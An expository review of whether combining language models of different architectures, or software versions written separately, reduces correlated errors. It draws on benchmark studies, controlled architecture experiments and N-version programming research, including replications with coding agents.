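Mixing models reduces shared failures without removing them, as Kim and colleagues illustrate with a hiring simulation. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If every firm used the same model, the same 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure may overstate shared errors. In a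 related simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest and most accurate models, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones.

### Newer models

Most models in both leaderboard studies date from 2023 and 2024, before sparse attention and linear layers became common in large models. Studies of newer models cover far fewer models.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems in October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63%, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Across pairs of models, the correlation between their lists of right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38 for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini to 0.65 for Claude and DeepSeek.

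If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two models' error rates and $r$ is the correlation, the share of problems that both get wrong is

$$e_1e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Claude and DeepSeek both failed on 42% of the problems, compared with 26% if their errors were independent. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini both failed on 28%, compared with 19%. DeepSeek solved about 22% of the problems that Claude got wrong, while Gemini solved about 45% of those that ChatGPT-5 got wrong, so the choice of a second model mattered a good deal.

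Herambourg and colleagues attribute the partial independence to differences in architecture and training, and conclude that architectural diversity helps models complement one another, but they didn't test this. DeepSeek V3.2 is the only one of the five with a fully published design, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the pairs with lower correlations are also less alike in design. The models also differ in their data, post-training and strengths. For example, DeepSeek solved only 10.5% of the biology and chemistry problems, while each of the others solved at least 40%.

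The scoring may also have produced some of the shared failures. Most of the team works for Omni Calculator, whose software supplied the official answers, and an answer had to match the software's displayed figure exactly after rounding. About 35% of all errors were precision or rounding errors. One problem asks for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy that weighs 3 kg. The official answer uses one rule of thumb, and DeepSeek was marked wrong for using another. If two models both used a different rule from the software's, they would count as failing together, even if neither made a mistake.

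In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about architecture. He asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left. Each model answered between 74.5% and 81.5% of the 3,000 questions correctly. All four were wrong on 172 questions, compared with the five or six expected if their errors were independent.

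The paper's main result is that the four models' errors followed similar patterns across the ten features. For each feature, Fukui calculated how often a model wrongly answered "yes" or "no" and subtracted the rate expected from guessing according to how common the feature is. The resulting error profiles correlated between 0.85 and 0.98 for every pair of models. He calls this convergence independent of architecture and attributes it to the text that all four models learned from.

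The subtraction makes the correlations hard to interpret. The expected rate for a feature is the same for all four models, so subtracting it adds the same pattern to every profile. Suppose two models have unrelated rates of wrong "yes" answers, spread evenly between 5% and 25%, while the expected rates are spread evenly between 5% and 90%. After the subtraction, the two profiles would correlate at about 0.95. Fukui reports that the uncorrected error rates converge less, as one would expect if the subtraction created part of the similarity.

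His other measure doesn't have this problem. The models' accuracies on the individual writing systems correlated at only 0.37 to 0.58, similar to the range on the calculation problems, so different models often did well on different scripts.

The 172 shared errors are better evidence of a common source. However, 44% of them concern whether people used a script for religion, and Fukui acknowledges that historians could reasonably disagree with his reference answers to that question. Without it, 97 shared errors remain. Shared training text is a plausible cause, but the study did not test the effect of training text or architecture, and three of the four models have unpublished designs.

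The newest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, appear in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026). Zou and Liu gave each model the names of several features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and asked it to estimate how strongly each feature would influence an outcome in a regression. Statisticians use expert guesses of this kind when they have little data.

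The errors of these guesses correlated between 0.93 and 0.99, both between repeated answers from one model and between the two companies' models. If $n$ guesses have equally large errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair correlates at $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, averaging 20 guesses reduces the typical error by only about 2%, compared with 78% if the errors were independent. Consistent with this, Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers from Gemini was no more accurate than a single answer.

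They traced much of the shared error to the models reporting how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, when the regression needs its effect with the other features held fixed. The two can differ a lot for house prices. Homes with more rooms may cost more mainly because they are in richer areas, so the number of rooms could matter little once income is fixed. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem.

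When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with neutral labels, Claude returned the same uninformative guess every time, and Gemini's guesses were zero or close to it. The informative guesses, including their shared errors, therefore came from what the models had learned about the named features, which points towards training text as the source. But the study covers only two models, both with unpublished designs, so it can't show whether a different architecture would have learned something different from the same text.

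## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the data

To find out whether two designs learn different things from the same text, researchers have to train both on that text. Released Llama and Mamba models differ in their layers, but also in their data, their post-training and sometimes their ancestry, and any of these could make them get different questions wrong. If two models are trained on the same sequences in the same order and differ only in their layers, any difference between them comes from either the layers or chance. Repeated runs of each design show how much is chance.

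Some unwanted differences remain even then. A learning rate that suits a transformer may not suit Mamba. Researchers can use the same settings for both, which may handicap one, or tune each separately, which changes more than the architecture. Models of similar size also seldom have the same number of layers. A Mamba with 130 million parameters has 24, for example, while the comparable Pythia transformer has 12.

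### Three architectures on identical text

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a Pythia transformer with 160 million parameters, a Mamba with 130 million, and an RWKV, a modern recurrent network, with 169 million. They ran each design six times, with a different random seed each time to set the starting weights and the order of the text. For a given seed, all three designs received the same sequences at the same steps, split by the same tokenizer. Each run lasted 4,000 steps and covered about 2.1 billion tokens of web text.

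For the test, they took about 78,000 sentences from another web collection and removed any that occurred in the training data. They picked one word in each sentence and recorded the log probability that each model gave it. From step 80 on, after only about 42 million tokens of training, the log probabilities from any two models correlated at 0.93 or more, whether or not the models shared an architecture.

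Simple word statistics explain much of this agreement. Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three numbers: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in the training text, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. For the second number, if "invoices are payable within" occurs 1,000 times and "30" follows it 600 times, the statistic for "30" is 60%. If the five words never occur together, the method drops the first one, counts again and multiplies the result by 0.4.

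The three numbers explained the most variation in log-probabilities early in training, between 86% and 98% depending on the model. At that point a model has learned little beyond which words are common. The share explained then fell sharply, but after the first steps it never dropped below half, even for a Pythia transformer with 12 billion parameters. In all three architectures, word frequency first gained influence, then lost it to the five-word statistic, and then both levelled off.

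A shared tendency like this can produce shared errors. Other studies, which Michaelov and colleagues cite, found that large models keep predicting common phrases even where the context makes them wrong. In the law firm's contract, "30 days" is the common phrase, but the right number is 45. If a transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV all predict "30 days", changing the layers won't remove the error.

A correlation of 0.93 still leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both models and correlate at $r$, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

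$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 3 in natural logarithms, an invented but plausible value. The result is 1.12, or a factor of about three, so on roughly a third of the words one model would give the right word at least three times the probability the other does. The correlation is high mainly because some words are far easier to predict than others, and any competent model learns which.

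0.93 is also a lower limit for both kinds of pair, so by itself it doesn't show whether changing the architecture adds to the difference between seeds. The comparison slightly favours architecture, because two designs with the same seed are trained on the text in the same order, while two seeds of one design aren't.

The largest limitation is scale. LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, trained on about 1,100 times as much text as these models. Michaelov and colleagues observe that models do well on benchmarks only after the phase dominated by simple statistics. Their Mamba and RWKV models are small and stopped training early, and they caution that larger ones could develop differently. The main test is also limited because it measured how well the models predict ordinary words. Two models could match closely on that and still fail on different hard questions.

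### Features and circuits

Models may agree on ordinary words but compute them differently, so other researchers have compared their internals. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-160M and the 130-million-parameter Mamba, both trained on The Pile. They trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features each on every layer of both models. These small networks break a model's internal vectors into separate features.

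They ran a million tokens through both models and recorded when each feature was active. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. To learn how well two sets of features could match at all, they repeated the search with a second Pythia model from a different random start, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the first Pythia.

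| What the Pythia features were matched against | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

A new training run lowered the match by 0.05, and a new architecture lowered it by another 0.02, so architecture had a smaller effect here than chance differences between training runs. Mamba's match may be inflated because it has twice as many layers, and so twice as many features to search, which raises the chance of finding a good match.

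More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart that correlated above 0.95, but the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Features with more complex meanings typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.8. Wang and colleagues found the same decline between the two Pythia models, so complex features differ between training runs even when the architecture stays the same. They warn that autoencoders find only some of a model's features and may miss rare ones, which could differ more.

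They then compared one algorithm, called induction, in detail. If a contract mentions "Aldous Finch" on page 1 and the word "Aldous" comes up again on page 60, a language model will usually predict "Finch". In a transformer, one attention head marks "Finch" as the token that came after "Aldous". When "Aldous" appears again, a second head looks for a token with that mark and copies it.

To find the equivalent in Mamba, Wang and colleagues replaced individual internal values with those from a text in which a different word followed the first "Aldous". The probability of "Finch" fell most when they changed the recurrent state in layer 17. Mamba's short convolution had combined "Aldous" and "Finch" and written the pair into that state, and Mamba read it out at a later token. The algorithm is the same as the transformer's, except that Mamba wrote the pair into its state one token late, at the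 word after "Finch". Wang and colleagues don't know why.

The convolution that carries out this algorithm also made small Mamba models fail on reversed sequences. Two models can therefore use the same method on most text and still have different weak points, because they implement it with different components.

### How the two families spread what they know

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026), Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the overall shape of the internal vectors in Pythia and Falcon transformers with that in Mamba models of the same sizes, 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used about 500,000 token vectors from each layer.

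The vectors varied mostly along a single direction in the transformers, but much more evenly across all the dimensions in the Mamba models. Attention seems to be the cause. In Jamba2, a hybrid with 3 billion parameters, each attention layer made the main direction more dominant, and the Mamba layers after it gradually undid the change.

This difference had little effect on where the models stored facts. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave the models Wikipedia sentences about subjects such as capitals and occupations, then trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the internal vectors and limited how many dimensions each classifier could use. Both families needed about the same number of dimensions to reach the same accuracy. Removing the main directions also reduced accuracy about equally in both families, so a transformer's dominant direction doesn't hold an outsized share of its factual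 knowledge.

To compare the vectors of two models directly, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two models' vectors for the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one model's vectors are rotated, so the two models may store the same pattern in different dimensions. After adjusting for the dominant direction, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found low similarity between the families on general text and much higher similarity among sentences about one kind of fact. Tokens also tended to have the same nearest neighbours in both families.

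Some of this agreement appears early. Pythia's local patterns matched the finished Mamba's after about 4% of its training, while its overall shape took about 25% to settle. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz acknowledge that the study is correlational. Reading a fact from a model's vectors doesn't prove that the model uses it to answer.

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (October 2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, studied a wider set of models, comparing four transformers from four organisations with the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba. They gave each model 160 short texts and noted, for each text, which other text had the most similar internal vector. They then counted how often two models had the same nearest neighbour for a text.

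| Pairs of models | First set of texts | Second set of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two transformers | 0.388 | 0.474 |
| Mamba and a transformer | 0.230 | 0.306 |
| Chance | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The four pairs that included Mamba were the weakest of the ten in both sets, but even the weakest was at least 35 times above chance. The five models weren't all trained on the same data, so the gap could come from either data or architecture. However, Mamba and Pythia were both trained on The Pile, and they still matched less well than any two transformers, including those trained on different datasets. On this measure, a shared architecture seems to matter more than a shared dataset.

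Other results in the same study weaken that interpretation. The gap almost vanished at three quarters of each model's depth and was largest in the final layer. Gabriel and colleagues represented a text by the average of its token vectors, which they think may understate Mamba. When they instead fitted linear maps from one model's vectors to another's, the most accurate map was between Mamba and a transformer, SmolLM2. Mamba's vectors may therefore hold much the same information in a different arrangement.

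They also tried using the position of each question's vector to choose which of the five models should answer it. This didn't beat always using the strongest model on any of the four types of task. The failure may mean that the models' strengths didn't complement one another, or only that the vectors didn't predict which model would be right. The most promising sign was that Pythia's correct answers clustered together, but this was because it got 21 of 24 factual questions right and none of the 24 arithmetic ones.

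### Changing the share of full attention

Replacing every attention layer is a drastic change, and most large hybrids replace only some. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a suite of models that vary in the share of layers replaced. The suite combines each of five kinds of linear attention with different amounts of full attention, at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained all the models with the same recipe.

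The study tracked massive activations, a few numbers in a model's internal vectors that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In a standard transformer, they stay large through most of the middle layers. In the hybrids, they peaked just before each full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. Su and colleagues also measured how much of a peak remained in the linear layers before the next peak. The table gives this share for the 1.3-billion-parameter models.

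| Linear layer | How it forgets | 1 full-attention layer in 12 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | at a fixed rate | 19% | 60% | 85% |
| HGRN | gate set by the token | 7% | 40% | 93% |
| GLA | gate set by the token | 27% | 52% | 88% |
| DeltaNet | delta rule | 23% | 45% | 84% |
| Gated DeltaNet | delta rule and gate | 18% | 27% | 78% |

The hybrids became more like an ordinary transformer as their share of full attention increased. The type of linear layer mattered most at the middle setting and much less when one layer in three used full attention. Hybrids with that much full attention may therefore be more like one another, and more like a pure transformer, than the names of their linear layers suggest.

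Deleting the four largest activations before each full-attention layer cut average accuracy by between 22% and 64%. But the results concern activity inside the models, and don't show whether a hybrid with one full-attention layer in 12 fails on different questions from one with one in three. Someone could find out by giving every model in the suite the same test and comparing their answers question by question.

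Other groups have trained matched hybrids and compared their scores. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) compares the recall and common-sense accuracy of models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports that hybrids beat single-type models given the same amount of data. Average scores don't show which errors the hybrids share with a transformer.

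### Small recurrent networks and transformers

Small synthetic tasks take little compute, so every design can be trained many times. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, from 2026, compares two-layer transformers with LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of recurrent network. It uses five tasks, including modular arithmetic, bracket matching and retrieval, and averages each comparison over eight seeds.

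The two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, resembled each other more than either resembled the transformer. On a task with nested brackets, their similarity index was 0.90, compared with 0.55 to 0.68 between a recurrent network and the transformer. This is good evidence that a large change in architecture can lead to a different internal solution even when the data are identical.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to compare architectures fairly. The recurrent networks did much better than the transformer under the fixed training settings, so part of the gap may come from whether a model had learned the task. The models were also moderately similar even when all of them performed near chance, so two models can look alike because they process the same inputs, without having learned anything in common.

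### Overlap of data and task

The opposite experiment keeps the architecture and changes the data. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models. For the language models, they split a text collection into 80 blocks and varied the share of blocks that both models trained on, from none to all. They used six seeds for text and ten for images.

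They also varied the task alone, using the same images of coloured shapes combined with digits throughout. They trained one model to name the shape and the other to name the digit. In other pairs, both models had to name some of the same attributes, and where the tasks overlapped most, both named shape, digit and colour.

In nearly all the experiments, similarity rose as the models' data or tasks overlapped more, and it rose most when both overlaps increased together. Because Li and colleagues controlled the overlap, this is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation among released models. But both models in a pair had the same kind of architecture, so the study can't show whether data matters more than architecture.

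Nearly all language models learn to predict the next token, and many learn from the same web pages, whatever their architecture. Michaelov and colleagues think that the shared task of predicting the next token may be the largest cause of the similar phases in their models, since transformers trained on The Pile went through the same phases as those trained on a smaller web collection. This can happen even if the two collections share few documents, because common English words and phrases are much the same in both.

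If the training task is that important, a diffusion model may differ more from a transformer than Mamba does, even though its layers are more like the transformer's. The diffusion model learns to fill gaps in any order, while Mamba learns to predict the next token, as the transformer does. No experiment here tests this.

The best evidence on whether data or architecture affects errors more comes from image classifiers. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that classifiers' errors tended to differ more after a change of dataset than after a change of architecture. Researchers could train small language models with every combination of two architectures and two datasets to measure how much each contributes to their errors.

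### Similar averages and different errors on rare inputs

Training itself explains how two models can behave alike on average and differ on unusual inputs. The optimiser reduces the average prediction error over all tokens, so an input that occurs rarely has almost no influence. Suppose a certain kind of clause accounts for one token in 100,000. One model gives the right word a probability of 90% and another gives it 1%. The difference in their average error is

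$$\frac{\ln(0.90/0.01)}{100{,}000} = 0.000045$$

Average errors are usually around 2 or 3, so the two models would look identical, even though one would almost always get that clause right and the other would almost always get it wrong. Where training has so little influence, the random start and the architecture affect a model's behavior more.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compares a transformer and a Mamba model of the same size, trained on the same synthetic comparison task. Mamba was perfect on problems like those in its training, but its accuracy stayed near zero on problems outside that range, which the transformer learned to solve. Training both models to write out their reasoning helped the transformer but didn't fix Mamba's failure. Testing Mamba only on familiar problems would not have revealed this failure. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025)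 similarly reports that examining how models solve synthetic retrieval tasks reveals differences between architectures that don't show up in overall scores.

In that example, the transformer could catch Mamba's mistakes on unfamiliar problems, but Mamba could not catch the transformer's. A firm that replaced its second transformer with this Mamba would get a checker that makes different errors but is worse at checking.

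Scores for internal similarity can also hide differences on rare inputs. Suppose two models each represent a contract by one number, 1 if they treat the original payment term as still valid and −1 if they treat it as amended. They agree on 98 of 100 contracts, 49 of each kind. On the other two, one model gives 1 and −1 and the other gives −1 and 1. The CKA is $(96/100)^2 = 0.92$, which makes the representations look nearly identical. If each model is wrong on one of those two contracts and right on all the others, their errors never coincide, and comparing their answers would reveal both errors.

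In released models, too, greater internal similarity did not go with more agreement on answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 16 transformers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. Internal similarity was slightly higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). It was also much higher in the layers before a model's answer formed (0.875) than in the later ones (0.274). Models may process a question in similar ways and differ mainly in how they turn it into an answer.

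That interpretation is plausible, but the measure is weak evidence for it. In Usama and Chang's comparison, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the networks' design rather than from what they learned. The 16 models also had different training data.

On rare inputs, a new random initialization may matter as much as a new architecture. Wang and colleagues found that the complex features that matched poorly between Pythia and Mamba also matched poorly between two Pythia models. If those features determine how models handle hard cases, a firm could get some of the variety it wants by training the same architecture a second time.

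## N-version programming and what it implies for mixing architectures

In 1978, Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which $N$ teams work separately from one specification, a computer runs all their programs on every input, and a voter outputs the majority answer. The benefit depends on whether separately written programs fail on different inputs. Engineers argued for years about whether they do, and the theory they developed also applies to using language models with different architectures to check one another.

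### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three versions fails on a share $p$ of inputs and the failures are independent. The vote goes wrong when two or all three versions fail, which has probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If three versions fail independently, each with probability $p = 0.1$, their majority vote fails with probability 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. With five versions, the figure is 0.86%. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, the vote fails about three times in a million. Voting leaves the failure rate unchanged when each version fails half the time, and raises it when they fail more often. With three versions and $p = 0.6$, the vote fails 64.8% of the time.

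This arithmetic led some proponents to argue that the individual programs could be cheap. According to Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), someone suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. Others proposed testing two versions against each other on huge numbers of inputs and treating agreement as proof of a correct answer, so that no one would have to prepare an answer key. A law firm that trusts a summary because two models agree on it makes the same assumption.

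Some safety systems ran two programs side by side. When the programs disagreed, the slat and flap control on the Airbus A310 disconnected, and the railway signals around Gothenburg turned red.

### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

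Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, since a shared set could have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson measured the excess as

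$$z = \frac{K-\mu}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

where $K$ is the observed number of joint failures and $\mu$ the number that independence predicts (the exact formula differs negligibly). They report $z = 100.51$, so $\mu$ was about 126, a tenth of what they observed. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, although the programs' individual failure rates imply less than one such input if they were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

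About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. However, the same mistake didn't always cause the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which causes errors in borderline cases because of rounding, but their programs failed together on only eight occasions.

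The common faults involved programs from both universities, so the students couldn't have copied them from their neighbours. In a questionnaire, they also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

### The dispute that followed

The strongest objections came from Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. They argued that the experiment used a casual classroom process, a small problem and too little testing. In their own later study, teams wrote six programs in six languages under strict rules, and of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. They took this as evidence that careful development can keep similar errors rare.

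Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the six-language study counted identical faults but never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. The study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams little room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included Kelly had tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

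The reply is convincing on independence. The critics may still have been right that stricter development reduces shared faults, but nobody had compared two development methods on the same problem.

Voting helped in the 1986 experiment, but much less than theory predicted. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 0.0001%.

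### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact. The difficulty $\theta(x)$ of an input $x$ is the share of programs that fail on $x$, among all those that programmers might write for the specification.

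Now pick two programs at random. On a given input, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$ and the two choices are separate, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over inputs and $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance. The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs chosen this way therefore fail together more often than independent ones on average, unless no input is harder than another.

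Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the remaining 99% cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.5%, so if two randomly chosen versions failed independently, they would both fail on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. But they can fail only on the hard inputs, where both fail a quarter of the time. Their true joint failure rate is 0.25%, 100 times higher. Majority voting among three versions doesn't help, because two or more of them fail on half the hard inputs, so the vote fails on 0.5% of all inputs, the same as a single version.

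An earlier example of shared errors has the same structure. Two models each got 20% of 1,000 questions wrong and failed together on 12%, only because the same 333 questions were hard for both. The square of the average failure rate is 4%, and the variance in difficulty across questions accounts for the other 8%.

Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding versions always helps. For $N$ versions, they replace $\theta^2$ in the average with the probability that a majority fails. As $N$ grows, a majority failure becomes less likely on inputs where fewer than half of all versions fail, and more likely on inputs where more than half fail. Suppose 60% of versions fail on each of 1% of inputs, and 1% of versions fail on each of the others. A single version then fails on about 1.6% of inputs on average and a majority of three on about 0.7%, but the majority's failure rate rises toward 1% as $N$ becomes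 very large.

| Versions | Share of inputs on which the vote fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.590% |
| 3 | 0.678% |
| 5 | 0.684% |
| Very many | close to 1% |

Three versions are best here because adding more improves the vote on easy inputs, where it was already nearly perfect, and worsens it on hard ones.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered versions that come from different development methods. If method A has difficulty $\theta_A(x)$ and method B has $\theta_B(x)$, one version from each fails together with probability

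$$\mathrm{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = \mathrm{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathrm{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike it, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended the result to hardware, where engineers call simultaneous failures of supposedly independent components common-mode failures.

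The size of the benefit depends on how much A's hard inputs overlap with B's. In the next table, 1% of inputs are hard for A and 1% are hard for B, and the two sets may overlap. Half of A's versions fail on each of A's hard inputs, and the same holds for B.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 100 times |
| 50% | 0.125% | 50 times |
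| 10% | 0.025% | 10 times |
| 1% | 0.0025% | equal |
| 0% | 0% | better |

Halving the overlap halves the joint failures, which is a useful gain but still far from independence. The failures would be independent only if the inputs that are hard for one method were almost entirely different from those that are hard for the other.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes the two models by who decides what differs between versions. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, teams choose their own methods and diversity arises by chance, while in Littlewood and Miller's, a higher authority makes them use different methods. A firm that deliberately pairs a transformer with a hybrid is forcing diversity in the same sense. Forced diversity is not guaranteed to help, though. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001)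 and concluded that diverse versions can be expected to be more reliable than a single one, but found no agreement on how much more.

### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write files, run programs and correct their own errors. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal) into 69 configurations. Each configuration received the original specification and wrote one program.

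Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. The researchers ran the 48 passing programs on a million random inputs and then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three.

| | Single versions | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
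| Number | 48 | 17,296 |
| Without any failure | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. This comparison makes the agents' versions look more independent than they were, because about 85 of the 115 come from one very bad version, whose failures would often coincide with the others' by chance.

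The published totals reveal how the failures overlap. They match exactly if 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs, two others share 10 more, and every remaining failure affects one version alone. In that case, 5,406 groups contain at least two of the 18 and fail 419 times, and 46 groups contain the other pair and fail 10 times. The mean is then

$$\frac{5{,}406\times 419 + 46\times 10}{17{,}296} = 130.99$$

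which is the reported figure to two decimal places.

On this reading, faults shared by the 18 versions caused 157 of the average version's 387 failures, and voting reduced those only to 131. The other 230 failures came almost entirely from faults found in only one version each, chiefly the version that failed 10,469 times, and voting nearly eliminated them. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that the method is useful with coding agents. The results are good evidence that voting protects against one unusually bad program, but weaker evidence that it protects against mistakes that many agents make.

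The main shared mistake was geometric, as several had been in 1986. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has radius 5, while the circle through all three has radius 13. If the condition tests whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 6, the faulty program wrongly returns false.

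Changing the language or the agent system didn't prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of failing versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex, OpenAI's agent, was the only one of the five systems whose admitted programs never failed. The specification was clear about the circles, but it may have contributed to some other errors because two of its conditions don't specify how to compare angles near 180 degrees.

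A longer acceptance test might have been a better use of effort than voting. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests and a 98% chance in 10,000. Those tests need known right answers, but here the 48 versions could have helped. They disagreed on the circle inputs, and a programmer who looked into one disagreement would have found the fault.

The study covers one problem and one program per configuration. The launch specification has also been public for decades, so the models' training data may include it or discussions of it.

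### Mixing models in the July 2026 study

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more problems. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, and sampled each combination five times. They discarded the 40.8% of solutions that failed three basic tests, and counted a remaining solution as correct only if it passed every other test for its problem.

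Single solutions were correct 88% of the time, votes among three 90% and votes among five 91%. To separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the solutions, the researchers divided the improvement by the gain expected if failures were independent. The overall ratio was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so voting produced less than half of that gain. The next table shows how much each kind of variety contributed.

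| | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model mattered most, and each of the 12 models gained more from being combined with different models than with more copies of itself. The pair with the least similar failures, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five.

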